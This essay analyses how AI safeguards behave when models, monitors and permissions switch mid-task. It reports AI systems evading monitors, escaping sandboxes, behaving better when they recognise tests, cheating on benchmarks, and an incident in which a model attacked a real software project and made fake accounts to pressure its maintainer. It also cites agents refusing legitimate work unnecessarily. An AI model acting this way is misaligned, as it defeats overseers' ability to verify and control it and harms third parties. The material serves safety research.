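People trying to misuse an AI system can change their approach when its detector improves, unlike the ice that blocks an aircraft's airspeed probe. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. A classifier's error rate on past requests is a poor guide to how it will perform against someone searching for its mistakes. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and may then be able to reuse whatever worked. Limits on repeated suspicious requests make such repeated attempts harder.

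Safeguards have improved against such searches. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

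The AI system itself can also affect what a monitor can detect. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, so they miss any reasoning the model does without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

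In another test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The tests measure what models can do when asked, not how often they evade monitors unprompted.

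The problem also affects monitors that read a model's reasoning. Forkast reports that such a monitor caught less than 11% of cases when researchers prompted GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight. Asking models to report their own misbehaviour works poorly too. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report and none of the most serious ones.

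### Models that recognise tests

Developers test a model's behaviour and rely on the results once people use it. If the model can tell testing from use, the two become separate regimes, and the developers have verified only the first. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model behaves unsafely 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 96% of tests, the unsafe rate in testing is 1.4%. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, the unsafe rate in use is 9.6%. The tests have measured the model's behaviour correctly, but in the wrong regime. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, describes the worst case, in which a deceptive model appears harmless throughout testing and acts differently after release.

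AI models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) covers a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

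The 96% figure does not by itself show that the model can tell a test from ordinary work. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and if it raised the possibility just as often during ordinary work, it would not be distinguishing the two regimes. The important measures are how much that rate differs between tests and ordinary work, and whether the model's behaviour changes with its answer.

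### Does behaviour in tests carry over to real use?

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. *AI safety at the frontier* summarises a 2025 study in which researchers altered the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert actions (hidden departures from what the model should do) from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves.

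peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. It said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious traps did not carry over. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

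Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 by looking inside the network for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, these signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

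OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

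These findings are compatible if the model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its awareness of being in one. In peralice's experiment, the added sentence revealed that behaviour was being examined, which comes close to stating the purpose. If that explanation is right, developers cannot correct test results by subtracting a fixed amount, because a wrong guess can make a model look worse than it is. They have to compare tests with real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. Outside evaluators usually cannot make this comparison because they don't have the records of real use.

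A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

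In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Better recognition of the regime would therefore not have been enough to stop it. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

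### Signals that the model cannot change

One response is to rely less on text and more on facts that neither the user nor the model can change. For example, a server can check whether an agent holds a password for the live database without asking the agent what it is working on. If the agent has no such password, a wrong regime label cannot lead it to delete data from that database.

Permissions can also be used to set an AI system's regime, so that it doesn't have to be detected. Without a route to the internet, the July exercise would have stayed a simulation whatever Mythos 5 concluded about its targets. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must therefore prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous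 capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that the institute added before resuming most of its evaluations.

Verified identity can also change how likely a flagged request is to be high-risk. In the earlier example, that chance was 1%. If verified researchers are 100 times less likely than other users to send high-risk requests, and the classifier has the same error rates for both groups, the chance for a verified researcher's flagged request falls to about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic uses identity this way in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology.

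These signals can also be wrong. A thief can use a verified account, and a genuine penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them. Verifying a user's identity also doesn't show whether the model will stay within its instructions. An agent with broad permissions may be able to grant itself more, so the system that issues permissions has to be outside its control.

OpenAI tried to make users' intent matter less in GPT-5 by introducing "safe completions", which train the model to judge whether its answer is safe instead of whether the user is good or bad. A question about a toxin can get a general explanation without instructions for making it. OpenAI found that this improved safety, especially on dual-use requests. The model must still judge how much detail is too much, and the method helps less with actions such as deletions, which have no harmless general version.

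### Treating doubt as the riskier regime

When no reliable signal is available, a system can assume the most dangerous of the plausible regimes. For example, an agent that cannot tell whether a database is live should treat it as live. Similarly, under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, as cheema quotes them, the model may remark that it seems to be in a test but should act as though the consequences may be real. In the July exercise, Mythos 5 instead acted as though the consequences were not real.

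How burdensome this rule is depends on what the riskier regime involves. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 10,098 flags in the earlier example, the review would take 337 hours, or about 3.4 hours for each high-risk request found. Reviewers who see about 100 false alarms for every real one may also start approving requests without reading them.

Blocking requests can reduce safety as well as convenience. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argues that broad access gives defenders a chance to repair systems first. A false alarm in cybersecurity can therefore leave a real flaw open, so it isn't always obvious which regime is riskier. Where wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing it could both do serious harm, a service can let the model find and repair the flaw but require proof of authorisation before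 it runs anything against a live system.

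## What can go wrong when AI safeguards change during a task?

When a service changes an AI system's model, monitor or permissions partway through a task, the new setup starts from the state the old one left. Engineers verify an aircraft's landing mode for a known set of starting states, but developers usually test a model or monitor on a single request or a fresh task, where it inherits much less from earlier work than it does after a switch.

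### What crosses the switch

| What crosses | Assumption it can break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The earlier replies were sound, and the model can build on them | A weaker model continues a plan that it could not have made |
| Stored memory | Background facts about the user are true and current | A note from last month describes the user as an authorised tester |
| Half-finished files | The software works at the start | A test fails because the first model had made only one of two linked edits |
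| Granted permissions | The agent can do only what the new rules allow | A password from the previous stage still opens a database |
| The previous monitor's suspicions | Nothing odd has happened so far | A new monitor lets one strange command pass, although the old one had flagged four |

A server can cancel permissions, but the next stage often needs the other items carried over from the previous one. Even ordinary background text can change a monitor's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to harmless queries, and monitors that check user inputs changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases. A monitor that takes over late in a task receives many such documents.

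OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and ChatGPT could use a mistaken note in later conversations that give no other cause for concern.

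### Experiments that change the model

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) changed the model for only the last reply of a conversation. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. For comparison, they had the final model write the whole conversation.

Switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points on Multi-IF, which adds instructions about format and wording over three turns. It changed the score by at most about 4 points out of 100 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. The effect depended on which model took over from which. GPT-5-nano, a small model, gained 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies, partly because Sonnet followed the early instructions better. Claude Haiku 4.5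 lost almost 8 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

An agent that takes over a task inherits files as well as text. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through 500 programming tasks, using a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies. The second model always received the edited files. In one version it also received the full history of the first model's work, and in another it received only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

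| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Switch with full history | Switch with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |

The single-model scores differ between rows because each row includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

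A safety fallback usually switches from a stronger model to a weaker one, as in the first two rows. When given the full history, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger one's advantage in the Claude pair and 79% in the GPT pair. This helps a user whose harmless request triggers a false alarm, but a history containing the stronger model's plan may also pass on some of the ability the fallback is meant to withhold. Ganz and colleagues measured ordinary programming, so their results do not show how large this effect would be on a dangerous task.

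In the opposite direction, the stronger model did better with the files alone than with the weaker model's history as well, and better still when it started again from the original files. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history. For the GPT pair, restarting also solved more tasks but cost $0.51 instead of $0.36. A restart also returns the model to the kind of start that developers test. The monitor should still receive the whole record, or each restart would erase the evidence against a misbehaving agent.

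These experiments measure whether the work is correct, but a few others measure safety. In one, Anthropic asked later Claude models to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.1 had scored 97.2% on single messages involving clear risk, but that score did not predict its poor performance in these conversations. The two tests used different messages, so the inherited history may not explain the whole gap.

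Models recovered much less often from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected itself 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies. It attributes part of the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of such a move. The researchers took chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, and had other models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of replies. The rate in the original replies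 was 86.2%, but the researchers had chosen those passages because they were harmful. A fairer comparison is GPT-4o's rate when it answered the same messages again, which was 50.3%.

The newer model therefore did much better in the same conversations. But Moore and colleagues never fed its replies back into the conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether the user and the model would have recovered together over the following messages.

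*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested agents that inherit a log of harmful actions. It found that under neutral instructions, the leading Claude and GPT-5 models never chose another harmful action, while models from Google and DeepSeek did so in 37–76% of scenarios.

All of these experiments change the model. No published experiment appears to have changed only the monitor or only the permissions mid-task. In none of these experiments was the switch triggered by a safety classifier, as it is in a real fallback. A classifier triggers the switch when the conversation already looks dangerous, so results from switching at fixed or random points may be too optimistic.

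### Safeguards in long conversations

A safeguard can also weaken when nothing switches. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved further, by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. The results are encouraging, but the tests differ too much to combine into a single trend.

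Smaller open models can become much less safe over a long adversarial conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three of them against a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request. A safety classifier rated 85–100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38–61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15–44%. Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the replies kept getting less safe, so the latest message alone does not explain the decline. The study used only two harmful requests and one classifier.

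Other studies found no such decline. *ADVERSA* (2026) put leading models under sustained pressure and found that they moved towards refusal in conversations where no attack succeeded. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing a character refused more unsafe requests as the dialogue went on, though in some dialogues they also refused more harmless ones. But Moore and colleagues, using real conversations with vulnerable people, found that adding 350 earlier messages increased how often models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A long history can make a model either more compliant or more cautious.

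Monitors also tend to miss more harmful content in longer texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 monitors on harmful passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. Average detection fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution by harmless text rather than length itself. At the greatest length, the most robust monitor still detected 69%, while another detected almost nothing.

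Checking long text in chunks reduces the dilution, and in one version it raised the average score of six monitors by 22%. But *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) both point out that monitors that each see only one step may miss harm spread over several. A monitor that takes over late in a task therefore needs the full record and a separate, short list of what earlier monitors flagged. Without the list, it may miss the important lines among thousands of routine ones.

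### Switching for one message or for the whole conversation

Claude's fallback stays in effect until the user switches back, while ChatGPT's 2025 safety router routed each message separately. A third, hypothetical rule would use the safer model for a flagged message and the next three.

The table extends the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages. We assume that it also catches 80% of sensitive messages, that errors are again independent, and that nobody switches back by hand.

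| Rule | Unnecessary fallback replies in 30 ordinary messages | Unprotected replies in 10 sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for each message | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Hold for three more messages | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Stay for the rest of the conversation | 7.7 | 0.25 |

Under these assumptions, the middle rule gives nearly all the protection of a lasting switch with less than a third of the unnecessary fallbacks. But real errors tend to cluster. If a detector misses one message because the user writes indirectly about suicide, it will probably miss the next one too, and no holding rule helps until something triggers the first flag.

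In control terms, the per-message rule has a minimum dwell time of one message and no hysteresis. It would change models about three times on average during the ten sensitive messages, and each change is a handover with the effects described above. The lasting rule has an unlimited dwell time on the weaker model, which prevents repeated switching but means that after a false alarm the weaker model handles every later message.

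The lasting rule can still cause repeated switching if the user keeps returning to the stronger model while the flagged text is in the conversation. Unlike old errors in an aircraft supervisor's scores, text in a chat history does not fade over time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* suggests editing the message before trying again. Editing resolves many false alarms, but when an alarm is genuine, a service that relied only on the visible conversation would lose the evidence.

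The comparison with control theory is only an analogy. A dwell time guarantees stability only because a Lyapunov function falls at a known rate under the correct controller. No comparable quantity is known to fall with each message a safer model answers, and the experiments on long conversations show that some models get worse over time. No theorem supports a holding period of three messages, so it needs to be tested on real conversations.

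Hysteresis also works best when the measured quantity has to pass through the values between two thresholds. An aircraft's speed does this when it rises from 147 to 153 metres per second, but a conversation can go from a recipe to a suicide note in one message. Users also react to the switch. Someone who sees a notice that the safeguards have changed may rephrase the request, leave, or start a new conversation in which the old flag no longer applies.

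### When a safeguard interrupts the work

A classifier can stop a reply after the user has read half of it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat such partial output as incomplete and discard it. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also allows a fallback model to either write the answer again or continue from the partial output. Continuing avoids rewriting the first part, but the new model then builds on the text the classifier cut off.

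Switching models partway through an answer can cause a tool call, a model's request to run a program or a search, to be repeated. When the second model continues a partial answer, example code in Anthropic's *Fallback credit* leaves out tool calls that have no recorded result. This is harmless if those calls have not run. But if a developer's software runs each call as soon as it arrives, the call may already have taken effect. The second model would have no record of it and might, for example, send the same payment again.

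Anthropic also advises developers to reset the context automatically after a refusal. A reset removes the flagged text, so it can end a loop of repeated refusals. But it does not undo changes to files or revoke a password.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent must switch off a shop's payment system, update the database and then switch payments back on. If a monitor blocks the last command, the shop can't take payments. Software engineers reduce this problem by grouping linked changes so that a database applies all of them or none, and by preparing a way to undo each step. The monitor must be able to identify where these groups begin and end, because the safest moment to stop may be after the next command.

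In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks, such as just after its first edit or its first test result. At 110 points the task was unfinished, at 61 the agent had already solved it, and at the other 10 it had broken something that worked before. On a live system, a stop at one of those 10 points would leave customers with the fault until somebody repaired it.

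A second agent then took over from the same files. When it also received a record or notes from the first agent, it needed 20–59% fewer steps at the median than with the files alone. The share of tasks solved rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of record. One format was a fixed form listing the changed files, test evidence, remaining doubts and the risks of undoing the work. The second agent was instructed to check these notes against the files before relying on them.

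Pausing an agent is less disruptive than blocking it. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions, then built a monitor that reads the whole course of the work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped them stay within bounds for longer. But circumstances can change during a pause. For example, a colleague may edit the same file while the session waits for the user, so the agent has to check its starting point again.

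### A handover from test to production

The following protocol is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. A coding agent has repaired a billing program in a test environment, where it could delete files freely. It must now install the repair on the live system, known as production.

1. **Freeze actions.** The system lets the current group of linked changes finish, or undoes it, and then accepts no new commands. It also stops the agent's background programs and scheduled jobs. This protects against half-finished work and keeps the files from changing while others inspect them.
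2. **Revoke the old permissions.** A server outside the agent's control cancels every password and access right from the test stage before it issues new ones. The agent therefore never holds both sets, and its freedom to delete files does not follow it into production.
3. **Pass on the full record and the open flags.** The record comes from system logs, because an agent's own summary may leave out its mistakes. It includes every command and result, each approval, and the name of the model that wrote each step. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a testing tool that already records which model produced each response. The unresolved flags go in a separate list, so that the new monitor does not start without the old one's suspicions.
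4. **Run both monitors for an overlap period.** The agent tries the installation on a copy of the live system, and each command runs only if both monitors accept it. This protects against a blind spot in the new monitor and against suspicious behaviour that only the old one would recognise. The cost is more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of commands independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 commands rises from 39% to 63%.
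5. **Resume.** If no flag is still open, the server issues permissions for this installation only. The agent first checks that the live system has not changed during the freeze. A person approves the first few commands, which follows the advice of Khraishi and colleagues to watch the first turns after a switch closely. A tested backup protects against an error that both monitors missed.

If any of the first four steps fails, the agent stays frozen, which is safe here because the agent has not yet touched the live system. A freeze in the middle of the installation could leave the billing program half replaced. A switch at that point would need an extra step before the freeze to either complete the installation or restore the old version, and the old monitor would have to stay in charge until that step was done.

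## What would it take to verify AI monitors regime by regime?

A developer verifying the billing agent's move from test to production would need evidence about the monitor in each stage, the detector that decides which stage applies, and the switch itself. Control engineers derive such evidence from a small set of assumptions. AI oversight meets some of these assumptions exactly, has substitutes for others, and has no equivalent for the rest.

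### What the engineering proofs assume

| Assumption | Why a proof needs it | Position of AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the dynamics | To predict what the system does under each controller | Lacks it for the language model, but has it for much of the surrounding software |
| A measurable state | To choose and apply the right controller | Has it for permissions, files and commands, but not for intent |
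| Regimes that cover all conditions | To leave no condition without a verified controller | Has a substitute: the strictest rules apply to anything unrecognised |
| A guarantee inside each regime | To rule out failure between switches | Has it for some rules on an agent's actions, and only statistics for learned monitors |
| A handover condition | To make the next guarantee apply | Can check inherited permissions, but not whether an inherited conversation is safe |
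| A limit on how fast regimes change | To let the system settle before the next switch | Lacks a natural limit, but a developer can pause the agent |

A database's response to a deletion command follows from its code. A developer can read every number inside the language model's network, which is more than an engineer can measure on an aircraft, but nobody has a formula that turns those numbers into the quantity of interest, such as the chance that the next command will do harm.

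The pause only partly replaces a dwell time, because a paused agent does not settle the way an aircraft does. The pause helps only if someone uses it to check or repair the next starting state.

### Rules that a program can check exactly

An agent acts on other systems through tool calls, and ordinary software can check each call before it runs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies these checks, which it calls symbolic guardrails. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, a program can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer. The check works the same way regardless of the model's goals or inputs, much as the Simplex switch applies to any command from the untrusted controller.

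A developer has to state a rule precisely before a program can enforce it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents. The agent received no safety requirements in 61% of them and only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", in another 24%. Only five contained verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents built for one domain.

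The researchers then examined the rules for three such agents. They took the airline and car rules from existing benchmarks and had language models write the medical ones. They found that software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as comparing two values or asking the user to confirm, were enough for 88 of the 93. The table gives the results with GPT-5 as the agent.

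| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails block every violation of the rules they encode, so the violation rate with them is zero by design. Less predictably, success also rose for all three agents, although the airline gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the error message explains the broken rule and the agent can then try something else. The medical test included only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules, mainly because most of the others required medical expertise.

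The 33 requirements that software could not enforce involve tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation or common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably detect such a request. A developer could use a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation".

An exact check can also compare the wrong values. In the airline test, the agent supplies the customer's ID for the ownership check, so a customer who tricks the agent into entering the owner's ID would pass. Taking the ID from the login session would prevent this.

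Dividing an agent's work into regimes makes these rules easier to write. A developer can list the rules for an agent with eight tools and one job, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent must not do. Rules that depend only on the current call also simplify the handover. For example, the rule "No deletion on the live server without a recorded approval" holds whatever conversation came before the handover, so the switch needs no extra check for it.

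### Rules about the order of events

Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent must not email anyone outside the company after opening a customer's file. If the monitor changes between those two steps and the new one starts with an empty record, it will allow the email.

A method that Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use for monitoring suggests a remedy. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. After every step, the monitor rewrites the rule as whatever still has to hold. For the rule "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed", there are three possibilities:

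- If neither event happens, the rule stays the same.
- If payment comes first, nothing remains to check and the monitor reports that the agent has satisfied the rule.
- If shipping comes first, no later event can repair the mistake and the monitor reports a violation.

The rewritten rule contains everything the monitor needs from the past. In the email example, once the agent opens the file, the rule becomes "send no email outside the company". A service could pass that sentence to the next monitor, and would then switch monitors without losing any information needed to enforce a rule about sequences. Alamdari and colleagues did not test such a switch.

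The proof guarantees that the monitor's verdicts are correct if a separate program, the labeler, identifies every relevant event correctly. A simple program can recognise a shipping command, but recognising a "warm greeting" takes a language model, which makes mistakes. If a labeler is right about 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 40 steps is 33%. The labels still need testing because the proof covers only the monitor's logic.

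Separating the two tasks still helps. In three simulated environments, small language models that only labelled events, combined with the exact logic, matched or beat much larger models that judged whole logs alone. Giving the larger models the correct labels did not reliably help, so much of their difficulty lay in reasoning about order and timing. In artificial logs, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps for a simple rule but lost accuracy on a complex one. The large models in the first comparison included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and current models may do better.

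### How much a perfect test score proves

For a learned monitor, the evidence is statistical. Suppose the monitor fails in a fraction p of cases and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. The table shows what about 3,000 tests can establish if the monitors pass all of them.

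| What the developer tests | Tests for each | 95% upper bound on each failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all uses | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten regimes, each with its own monitor | 300 | 1.0% |
| The 90 ordered transitions between the regimes | 33 | 8.7% |

There are 90 transitions because each of the ten regimes can lead to nine others, and moving from test to production is a different handover from moving back. At the upper bound of 8.7% failures per switch, the risk of at least one failure in a task with five switches could reach 36%. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all 90 hold at once, each bound has to rise from 8.7% to about 20%.

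The 0.1% figure for the single monitor limits only its average failure rate over the test cases. If 30 of the 3,000 tests involve live databases, the monitor's failure rate on live databases could still be as high as 9.5%. A developer who reports results by regime has the same evidence and gets figures that look much worse, but readers can see where the evidence is weak.

Bounding every transition at 0.1% would take about 270,000 tests. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 for one run of a benchmark, and their benchmarks had 50 to 300 tasks. At that price, the tests would cost roughly $72,000 to $430,000. A large AI company could afford this, though it would have to pay again after any important change to the model or the monitors. Writing that many realistic, independent tests and judging the results correctly would be harder.

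Reducing the number of transitions is more practical. Every switch could go through a frozen state, as in the billing example, with each new stage starting from the files and a fixed form instead of the old conversation. Ten regimes would then need only twenty transitions, one into and one out of each, and 3,000 tests in total would bound the failure rate of each transition at 2%. Ivanov and colleagues similarly simplified their racing car's proof by giving all five modes the same precondition. A server can rule out other transitions by withholding permissions.

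One failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the monitor, the old results no longer count in full, because they came from a different monitor.

### Why the test cases may not represent real use

The 3/n formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, but developers usually write or select them, and their choices can greatly change the measured failure rate. Without guardrails, the medical agent in Hong and colleagues' study broke enforceable rules in 23% of ordinary tasks and 62% of tasks in which the user tried to manipulate it. The agent's failure rate in a hospital would depend on what the staff ask and how often someone tries to manipulate it, so neither figure measures that rate.

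Test cases may also be too similar to count as independent. A language model expanded 17 scenarios into 391 manipulative tasks, and the researchers ran 50 of them. If a monitor treated every task in a scenario alike, a perfect score on all 391 would amount to 17 independent results, with an upper bound of 16% on the monitor's error rate.

Random samples of real traffic have the right mix of requests but contain few harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are high-risk, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. A monitor that never raised an alarm would then get a perfect score. Developers therefore need real traffic to measure false alarms and deliberately harmful cases to measure misses.

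Even a large, varied test set provides little evidence about attackers who search for the cases it lacks, or about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The testers may also be wrong about the regime they are in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in a simulation that was supposed to be closed but was connected to the internet.

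### Specialised and general monitors

Separate monitors are worth the extra transitions only if specialisation makes them substantially better. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested safety rules that a coding agent loads according to the kind of work it is doing. They derived 15 sets of rules from 461 records of coding agents' failures and sorted them into five groups, such as running commands and changing project files. Before using a tool, the agent decides which group applies and loads the relevant rules, so it acts as its own regime detector.

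Dai and Wang ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each of 100 new tasks, with and without the rules. Every task included a step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file.

| Share of runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Provocative step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
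| Legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task completed correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules helped on these tasks, but the experiment does not show that sorting them by regime helped. Dai and Wang did not test the agent with all 15 sets of rules loaded at once, and a single general rulebook might have worked as well. The rules are only advice to the agent and don't block any of its actions. All the runs used the same software project, and the reviewers could see which runs had the rules.

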